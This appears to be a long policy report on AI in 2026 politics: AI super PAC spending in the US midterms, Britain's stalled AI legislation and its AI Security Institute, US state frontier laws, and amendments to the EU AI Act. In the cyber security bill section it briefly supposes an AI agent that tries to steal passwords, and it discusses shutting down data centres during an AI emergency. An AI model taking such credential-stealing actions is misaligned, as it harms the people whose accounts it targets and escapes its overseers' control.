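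The networks' totals add up to $117 million, but Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the difference arises because a tally of congressional races leaves out other spending, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Transfers also complicate the comparison, since Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, a Californian running for the House. Leading the Future spent about $27 million on primaries and $10 million on the general election, which together fall $17 million short of its reported total. Staff, polling and general advertising could account for the rest. The tracker's figure is better for comparing spending on congressional races because the tracker applies the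 same rule to both sides.

Other donors spent far more than either network. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times the two networks' combined total.

### Why 59% against 85% says little

Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects where its candidates were running. Stan reported that the super PAC spent its general election money mainly on safe seats. Earlier in the year, it had paid for ads in Republican primaries for districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described those districts as reliably Republican. The winner of a Republican primary in such a district will usually reach Congress with or without further help.

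An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that every candidate in a safe seat has a 97% chance of winning, every candidate in a close seat has a 40% chance, and the networks' money does not change anyone's chances.

| | Safe seats | Close seats | Expected winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 6 | 11 | 10 of 17 (60%) |
| Leading the Future | 38 | 10 | 41 of 48 (85%) |

The mix of seats alone produces almost exactly the real results. Public First also backed so few candidates that two more winners would have raised its win rate to 71%.

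A fair comparison would start by estimating each candidate's chance of winning before a network spent money on the race, using the district's past votes, whether the candidate already held the seat, and early polls. The sum of those chances is the number of winners to expect without the network, and only winners beyond that number would suggest that its spending helped. Researchers would need to treat primaries separately, include candidates the network opposed, and find similar candidates who received nothing for comparison. The estimates would still be imperfect. For example, Montana's first district was supposed to be reliably Republican, but Leading the Future's candidate there, Aaron Flint, lost to a Democrat.

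Even a fair comparison would measure how much money affects elections rather than how popular AI rules are. Curi found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) that both networks largely kept AI out of their television and digital ads. A voter persuaded by an ad about taxes, for example, has not expressed a view on testing AI models.

The winners may not vote as their backers hope either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". The network might still benefit from access to such members, since a few allies can delay or weaken a bill in Congress.

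### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. He then ran for Congress in a safely Democratic district in Manhattan. Leading the Future (2025) announced its first ads there in December and went on to spend more than $8 million against him. Three other AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores came a close second in the June primary.

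Bores's defeat reveals little about what voters thought of AI safety, though the AI industry's critics and supporters both drew lessons from it. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about the issue could choose either man, so Bores may have gained little from having written the law. The theories of issue competition predict this when a rival adopts the same position, though it is unclear whether Lasher was copying Bores. It is also hard to attribute the result to money, since the groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

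White, the writer who runs the tracker, thought the networks cared more about sending a message to other candidates than about one junior member of Congress, as quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). If what happened to Bores deterred legislators elsewhere from sponsoring AI bills, the $8 million had an effect that election results don't show. However, the campaign also hurt the industry. It mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a further planned donation of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI's employees.

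### The Senate race in South Carolina

Donald Trump, who won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, picked Darline Graham as the Republican candidate for its Senate seat. As the race tightened, American Mission (Leading the Future's Republican arm) and a closely linked group, Building the Future, together spent $4.8 million to support her. Some reports give only $2 million, which appears to be American Mission's share. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

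The winner, Annie Andrews, ran ads that called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data centre than about the cost of living. Andrews also proposed phone-free schools and more protection for children online. Her campaign was therefore about AI in a broad sense, but mostly about prices.

If nearly everyone who did not vote for Graham voted for Andrews, the Democrat, then Andrews won by about seven points, a 25-point swing since Trump's victory. AI could have contributed, but Democrats also won in Kansas, where they had not taken a Senate seat since 1932. A researcher would isolate the effect of data centres by comparing South Carolina's swing with that in similar states where neither the candidates nor the AI groups made data centres an issue.

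### Manny Rutinel in Colorado

Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado's eighth district is better evidence that a candidate can campaign on AI laws and win a contested seat. As a state legislator, he had sponsored what Curi called the country's first comprehensive AI bill, and according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), he made that record central to his campaign. Public First supported him. Newsweek, which rated every member of Congress, rated his opponent, the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, an "AI booster".

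That contrast gave voters a real choice, which the New York primary did not. But the Colorado law addresses discrimination by AI systems, not loss of control over them. Evans was one of many Republicans who lost House seats that night, several of them to Democrats who had not written an AI law.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of its count were AI boosters. This alone doesn't show that supporting AI hurt them, because Newsweek did not report how many Republican boosters won in similar districts. If 85% of all Republicans in vulnerable seats were boosters, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers to be boosters even if nobody voted on AI.

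### What the exit polls can show

Exit polls showed that many voters were worried about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Because 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described data centres as a top issue for a majority.

Voters could call any number of issues major factors, however, and about nine in ten did so for government corruption and for the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When the Republican polling firm Cygnal examined what had driven people's votes, AI came last at 1%, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Cygnal's respondents still put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. Voters can want strict rules but choose a candidate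 for other reasons, as polls before the election also showed.

A more specific claim is that 23% of voters considered AI and data centres important and favoured Democrats by 67% to 30%. Head Topics' *Voters Reject AI Giants* gives these figures without saying who conducted the poll, and dates the midterms to 2024. It calls AI and data centres "crucial factors" for the 23%, which is stronger than "important" and matches the top answer in the exit poll. So the 23% are probably part of the 56%, with the other 33% having chosen "major factor".

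Such figures normally differ slightly between versions. CNN's exit poll combines interviews before the election with interviews at polling places, and the pollsters later adjust the results to match the actual vote (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*). The 67–30 split is plausible, but it needs checking against a pollster's final table.

If it is correct, it does not show that AI changed anyone's vote. Suppose 530 of 1,000 voters chose Democrats and 450 chose Republicans. Of the 230 who called AI crucial, 154 voted Democratic and 69 Republican, or 29% of all Democratic voters and 15% of all Republican voters. This could happen even if every voter had settled on a party years earlier, as long as Democrats were about twice as likely to worry about data centres. Multiplying the 23% by the 37-point lead gives 8.5 points, but AI added that much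 to the Democrats' margin only if these voters would otherwise have split evenly.

Republicans do not necessarily lose votes when their supporters oppose data centres. Most people who identified as Republicans did not want a data centre in their area, but they predominantly voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

The best evidence that the issue did matter is an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. People who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographics. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Democrats dislike data centres more. But the researchers interviewed people only once, so they cannot tell which opinion came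 first. Trump had promoted data centres loudly, and some people who had turned against him may have turned against data centres as a result. Interviewing the same voters before and after a company proposed to build a data centre near them would be a stronger test.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters also decided directly on data centres in 41 local contests, and the side opposed to development won 40. These votes are better evidence of public opinion than the congressional races, because people were judging the policy rather than a candidate with a party label.

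The results are more varied than they look. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, pointed out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules on zoning and approval. Maine voters approved a 180-day pause, and the Kansas measure concerned a type of battery storage.

A local building ban also does not make an AI model safer, because the developer can train the same model elsewhere. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher bills when explaining their opposition. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry, and one of them wanted the technology "proven safe" before large-scale use. Support for the ballot measures is therefore a poor indicator of support for frontier AI rules. A legislator who relied on it could offer voters cheaper electricity and leave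 the most powerful models unregulated.

### A punished industry or a national swing

Some politicians and campaigners concluded that voters had punished the AI industry. Bores told Politico that siding with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it was needed. On this reading, the industry wasted its money and gave Democrats something to campaign against.

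Others saw a vote against an unpopular president. Trump's approval stood at 38% in early exit polls, and CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him, with the economy as the main complaint. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group unconnected with AI, also did badly, spending more than $558 million and losing its top five races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

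The national swing explains more than the backlash against data centres does, because it accounts for Republican losses in places with and without disputes over them, and for the failure of donors with quite different interests. The backlash could still have decided some close races, particularly in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted over billions of dollars in help for data centre companies. If it did, Republicans who had promoted data centres should have lost more ground since 2024 than Republicans in similar districts who had not. Combining Newsweek's ratings with district results would test this.

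There is even less evidence about AI safety in the narrow sense. Perhaps the clearest case is Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. He described AI as the most important issue but linked it to jobs and affordability, so his victory does not show what voters thought of the ban.

Democrats may have gained a reputation on data centres. A Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power put them 21 points ahead on the issue among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The sponsor opposes the Republicans' energy policies, and a single poll after a landslide cannot establish a lasting advantage. However, Newsweek's ratings are consistent with the poll. On a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster),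 Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the two parties were close on safety. Democrats had given voters a much clearer reason to associate them with opposing data centres than with controlling frontier AI.

Members of Congress may act on the first reading even if the second is more accurate. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects them to fear going against voters more than they fear the industry's spending. That fear could produce new commitments on AI safety. But voters were far clearer about what they wanted on data centres, and members can act on that without voting for any rules on AI models.

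## Britain: a manifesto pledge that lapsed, and what followed

Unlike Republicans in the United States, British parties have not campaigned to undo each other's work on AI safety. Labour took over an institute that the Conservatives had founded, and it also promised binding rules for certain AI companies. More than two years after Labour won the election, the institute is still running, but Labour has not introduced a bill to regulate those companies.

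### The summit and the institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious harm, but it placed no duties on the signatories. Large AI firms made a more specific commitment at Bletchley and at a second summit in Seoul, agreeing to test their systems with a new network of national safety institutes, according to Olson in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*.

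Sunak launched Britain's own institute at the same time, building on a taskforce of researchers his government had set up earlier that year. Relying on developers' cooperation suited him because he did not want to rush into regulation, and it let officials study the risks before deciding whether to legislate. By the 2024 election both main parties had argued for binding requirements, and they differed mainly over how soon to act.

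### How the bill kept slipping

Two weeks after the election, the King read out ministers' plans for new laws in the government's first King's Speech. He said they would "seek to establish" suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models. This was weaker than the manifesto's promise, and the list of bills published with the speech did not include one on AI.

In January 2025 Keir Starmer published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to get more data centres built and more AI into public services. A month later France hosted the next summit in the series in Paris, having renamed it the AI Action Summit. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration, although 61 other countries did, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The British government said it refused because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance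 and did not deal with national security, whereas the US Vice President, JD Vance, warned against regulating AI too much.

That same week, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and leave aside bias and freedom of speech, the subjects most likely to cause an argument with the new Trump administration. The new name worried people who cared about safety in the broad sense, but the institute kept most of its work on safety in the narrow sense.

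The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers wanted a larger version of the promised bill that would also cover copyright, which would delay it by at least a year. Artists and AI companies were already fighting over copyright, and according to Mondaq their dispute dominated the last stages of a separate bill on data. In September 2025 Britain signed a technology partnership with the United States, and American companies promised to invest billions of pounds in Britain. The partnership gave ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with those companies, though it did not forbid a British AI law.

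Members of Parliament kept asking what had happened to the pledge, and ministers gave answers that neither withdrew it nor set a date. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd wrote for the government that superintelligence had to be taken seriously but that existing rules already regulated AI. In December Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, pointed to the institute's job of building an evidence base. When another Labour peer asked for a timetable in January 2026, the minister Lord Leong replied that existing regulators would apply general principles such as safety and fairness, as recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In February he said that the government would legislate "where necessary" and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate*).

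Ministers may nevertheless have come closer to keeping the pledge than they admitted. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that a draft law existed and was lost in Starmer's last months in office. If so, opposition to regulation only partly explains why the pledge lapsed. A prime minister fighting to keep his job has little time for a technical bill that would divide his ministers and annoy the White House.

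### A new prime minister and a proposed ban

When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Politico reported that he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to the Greek news site Enikos. He did give Narayan that seat, but his government also abolished the science and technology department, which had been responsible for AI and was the only department with clear responsibility for writing a law on it. Narayan now works from the Cabinet Office and the business department, while the culture department has taken over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the main bill before Parliament that affects AI (Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*).

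Pressure for a law then came from within Labour. On 8 September the MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the authorities, which nobody can test before the system exists. The bill therefore also covers "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to building one, and would have the government monitor and restrict them (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Sobel also wanted Britain to lead other countries towards an international ban.

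More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government left open the possibility of narrower measures on threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. If the House does not finish debating a bill in time on such a Friday, a single MP can usually stop it by objecting. It is unclear whether the House reached Sobel's bill, and an account of Britain's plans for AI legislation published on 2 December did not mention it. An earlier private member's bill, which would have created a single AI regulator, had its first reading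 in the Lords on 4 March 2025 and got no further in that session, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025).

Sobel also tried to amend the cyber security bill to let a minister order British data centres to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment. Sobel called superintelligence a national security threat and described recent incidents as an early warning. Ministers refused, arguing that a British shutdown would not stop anyone abroad.

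That is a good objection to relying on the power to prevent superintelligence, since a developer could train its model in another country. It is less convincing if the emergency is an AI agent running in a British data centre, where a shutdown might limit the damage even if copies kept running elsewhere. Ministers would still need to know which data centre to shut down and what else depended on it, because hospitals and banks use the same data centres.

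### The clause in the cyber security bill

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan warned that a serious cyberattack on Britain was likely. He compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect child workers but the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He concluded in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also helps his critics, because Parliament created the inspectors by statute and let them enter mills whether or not the owners agreed, a power the AI Security Institute does not have over laboratories.

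Narayan repeated that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", almost the same words Lord Leong had used in February. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, replied that Narayan had announced "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro that ministers had promised only to consider, explore or look at measures (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

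A week later the government did propose a power, by adding a clause on AI to the cyber security bill. It said the aim was to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators disagreed about how far the clause went. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. On her reading, it would work through the essential services that the bill already covers:

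1. An energy company or data centre uses an AI model.
2. The model's developer then counts as a critical supplier to that service.
3. The government can inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test them.
4. Ministers can impose sanctions if the developer refuses.

Jack Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thought the clause was too weak. His *Cyber security* described it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. An agent that tried to steal passwords and failed would cause no incident, so nobody would have to report it. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

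Smith's description and Miller's could both prove accurate, because ministers would decide much of the detail in later regulations. Smith also objected to the process, because the government proposed the clause at the last stage for major amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it. Supporters of binding rules have reason to share that worry, since the clause would let ministers write lenient regulations as well as strict ones without a new act.

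The clause is the nearest the government has come to Labour's pledge. It could reach the handful of companies the pledge was aimed at, but only because their models help to run essential services. It would not let anyone stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

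### From the United Nations to the G20

Burnham first set out his international plan in September, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He said Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree one set of principles for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control the technology (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

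A declaration led by Finland had already called for AI to stay under human control and for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but neither the United States nor China did. Britain did not sign. Darren Jones, a Labour MP who had been in Starmer's cabinet, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and said Burnham could sign and then offer to negotiate terms with Washington, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

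Burnham's warnings were much sharper by 30 November, when he gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and he said AI tools had probably helped the attackers. The AI Security Institute had also written to tell him it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute was particularly worried that companies might soon use AI to build its own successors with little human involvement.

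Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered other countries the institute's help. His government had just set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). These decisions are hard to explain as empty publicity, although the £500 million covers a good deal besides frontier AI.

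He was more cautious about legislation. Asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree common principles first. Business Quarter reported that, as of 2 December, the government had no timetable for a domestic law. The government had again stressed the role of existing regulators in its formal reply to Parliament's human rights committee, which had asked for a comprehensive AI law.

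This order of events leaves little time to pass a bill before the next election, which must take place by August 2029. The G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. Ministers can introduce a bill before then, but if they wait for the summit, they will have little more than a year and a half to pass it. The government could still keep the pledge before the parliament ends.

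The summit may not produce the agreement either. According to Enikos, people familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that Burnham would need American and Chinese consent, and few of them knew what form his compact would take. One suggested a "coalition of the willing" that would go ahead without the other countries. This would prevent Trump from blocking the plan but leave out the countries where most frontier developers are based. Narayan has started looking for partners, and said on 3 December that Britain would work with India on technical standards (ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*).

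### Why ministers have not legislated

The government's first argument is that most of the developers are abroad. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the other leading laboratories are in the United States or China. Narayan has claimed that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

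Breese reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position". Owners can sue a developer that copies protected work without permission, but that is not a ban on training. Copyright also does little about models trained outside Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

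Critics can reply that a country may set conditions for companies that sell to its citizens, wherever those companies are based. The October clause applies that principle, so ministers seem to have partly accepted it.

A second reason is that access to models depends on developers' goodwill. The institute needs developers to hand over their systems before release, and British businesses need the finished products. Smith argues that regulation already delays releases, citing research which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, which has an AI law.

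Those numbers are weaker evidence against a British AI law than they look. Britain has no such law, so the 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or companies' own commercial plans. The difference of four releases per hundred is a better first guess at what a law like the EU's might add, though that assumes the AI law accounts for the whole gap. The harm could still be serious if one of the four was the model best at finding flaws in hospital software.

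Relying on goodwill has also failed at least once. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release, which Mondaq says raised fears that the United States wanted to keep new models under its own control. Ministers could take this as a warning not to upset American companies, while their critics could take it as proof that Britain needs a legal right to test. British officials seem to have tried both approaches. Hughes reported that they told companies they expected full sight of new models and threatened to legislate otherwise. By October the institute again had early access to major American models, according to ITPro. The threat may have helped, but so may negotiation with the US government, which WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions alongside work with the developers.

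Ministers also argue that rules need international agreement to work. Narayan said that companies are releasing increasingly capable models that anyone can download, and that Britain cannot be "an isolated island". A British law would not remove a dangerous model from a server in another country.

Sobel's answer is to do both. His bill combines a national ban with a duty to seek an international one. Jones's point about the Finnish declaration is harder for the government to answer. Britain refused to sign one international text in Paris because it was too vague, then stayed out of another that included a specific call for compulsory testing. This may be because the United States supported neither. Jones thought the institute's special access to American models was partly why the government wanted to stay close to Washington. If that is right, making a domestic law wait for international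 agreement gives a president who opposes such rules considerable influence over whether Labour keeps its promise.

The government can fairly argue that an agreement without the Americans would achieve little, and that Britain is more likely to persuade them if it stays on good terms with them. Nobody will know whether that is true until the talks have progressed.

### Where the other parties stand

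The Liberal Democrats have made the clearest attempt to go further than Labour. Nation.Cymru reported that their leader, Ed Davey, would use his conference speech in September to call for a treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI. He also wanted an international safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The party's 2024 manifesto was milder, calling for a clear regulatory framework for AI across all sectors. If Davey keeps returning to the subject, the Liberal Democrats could test whether a smaller party can make AI safety its own issue.

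Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, is closer to Burnham's position. Its MP Ben Lake led a Commons debate on AI risks on 19 November, arguing that regulation had fallen behind. He later welcomed the G20 plan, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

The current positions of the Conservatives, the Greens and Reform UK are harder to establish. The Conservatives held the summit and founded the institute, but their 2024 manifesto emphasised investment in computing power, and their most visible campaigners on AI risk have been individual peers. One of them, Lord Fairfax, secured a debate in January 2026 on keeping advanced AI controllable (House of Lords Library). One speaker asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and prevent its development in Britain (Parallel Parliament), but the peers who took part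 did not commit their parties.

The Greens promised in 2024 to regulate AI's harms and risks on a precautionary basis and to align Britain's approach with Europe's, which suggests they would support binding rules. Reform UK has no record in national government, and its view of rules for frontier developers remains unclear.

The main public argument has been inside Labour. Sobel, Jones and Lord Hunt, who asked ministers in January about an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament), all belong to the party, as do the ministers who turned Sobel down. This makes it difficult for a rival party to attack Labour as careless about AI, because some of the strongest demands for action come from Labour politicians. Voters who want binding rules also cannot tell from the party label whether they would get them.

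Labour promised binding rules before it won the election and postponed them afterwards, which fits the difference Chueri and Törnberg found between governing and opposition parties. But Labour is only one party, and Trump's return to power a few months after the election would have complicated any British government's plans.

### Why the institute outlasted the pledge

The institute has worked under three prime ministers from both main parties. Sunak founded it, Starmer's ministers renamed it, and Burnham relies on its advice.

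Once the institute had staff and a budget, it could keep running without any action from ministers. The pledged bill needed a minister to settle the copyright dispute, find parliamentary time and deal with the companies' objections, and every delay or change of personnel made it less likely to appear. When Burnham's government abolished the science and technology department, the institute's experts could carry on under other ministers, but a half-finished bill needed someone new to take it up.

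The institute also had few opponents. It could not fine a company or stop a release, so developers had little reason to campaign against it, and some gained free expert testing. Labour had supported it in opposition and did not need to close it to make a political point. Unlike Biden, Sunak had not tied AI testing to a cause that the other main party opposed.

Each government also found the institute useful. Sunak could point to it as a result of his summit, and Starmer's ministers could present it as a security body that worked well with the Americans. Burnham now offers its expertise to other countries as part of his G20 plan. The institute also employs more than a hundred technical experts, whom a new government would struggle to replace.

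The institute may have made the pledge easier to neglect. When MPs asked about regulation, ministers could point to the institute's research as evidence that they were acting. But the American technology deal, the copyright dispute and Starmer's political troubles could have delayed the bill anyway. The institute has also given supporters of a law some of their best material, including the warning that Burnham read to MPs.

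The institute's position is less secure than its record suggests. Mondaq reported that Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments in the Lords to the cyber security bill that would give the institute statutory powers. Ministers, however, had said in March that it did not need more powers. Without them, a developer can still refuse to let the institute test a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. If that happens again and ministers respond by legally requiring developers to submit models, they will have revived part of Labour's pledge because the institute needed access.

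## How commitments fared in US states, the EU, Canada, Australia and South Korea

Labour's pledge in Britain stalled before it became a bill. Several other governments published a detailed proposal or passed a law, then came under pressure to weaken it. Comparing these cases gives some idea of the conditions under which commitments survive.

### Frontier laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a free-market think tank. Broadly, developers must publish how they assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models, and report serious incidents to the state. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for more detailed rules.

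Two of the governors had resisted stricter bills. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It has no shutdown requirement, but it requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Democrats cast most of the votes for both bills.

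New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with support from both parties. The original text would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with wording close to that of California's law. The act's duties begin in January 2027.

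President Trump's order against state AI laws did not deter Hochul, who signed little more than a week later. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than the ones governors had earlier vetoed or derailed. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont had opposed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 he signed one, SB 5, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

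Newsom, Hochul and Lamont are all Democrats with little to lose by defying Trump. Republican states are a harder test, and the evidence there is less encouraging for supporters of state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed duties much like California's but withdrew his bill in 2026, though perhaps for reasons other than federal pressure. He plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If Utah and other Republican states pass such laws only after Trump leaves office, that would suggest federal pressure works mainly on his own party.

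### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado also passed a statute, the AI Act of 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. The act required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The legislature passed it largely with Democratic votes, and Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

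Federal pressure was strongest in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like the original where the two conflicted. However, Governor Polis had wanted changes since 2024, so he might have weakened the law even without the lawsuits.

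The difference between Colorado and the three frontier states fits the "partisan triggers" that Jacobson and colleagues identified. Colorado's act was about discrimination, on which the parties already disagreed and which Trump singled out in his order. The frontier laws address catastrophe and demand less. Governors who had rejected strict bills accepted disclosure requirements, while the one who had signed a strict law retreated towards notice requirements. Supporters of binding rules can treat disclosure as a base to build on, but these laws may be durable because they cost companies little.

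### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and adds duties to assess and reduce risks from the most capable ones. The bans and the high-risk rules mostly concern safety in the wide sense, while the added duties for the most capable models concern safety in the narrow sense.

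In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The amendment delayed duties on stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties on AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

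The table compares how party groups in the European Parliament voted on the original act and on the amending law. The figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The groups' reasons come from Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

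| Party group | For the AI Act, March 2024 | For the amending law, June 2026 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre right) | 153 of 158 | 167 of 168 | Supported it |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129 of 130 | 114 of 129 | Mostly supported it |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80 of 89 | 57 of 68 | Supported it but wanted more simplification |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 of 64 | 35 of 46 | Saw no need to reopen the act, but most voted in favour |
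| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 of 59 | 13 of 75 | Mostly abstained; wanted more simplification |
| The Left | 4 of 29 | 8 of 41 | Mostly opposed reopening the act |
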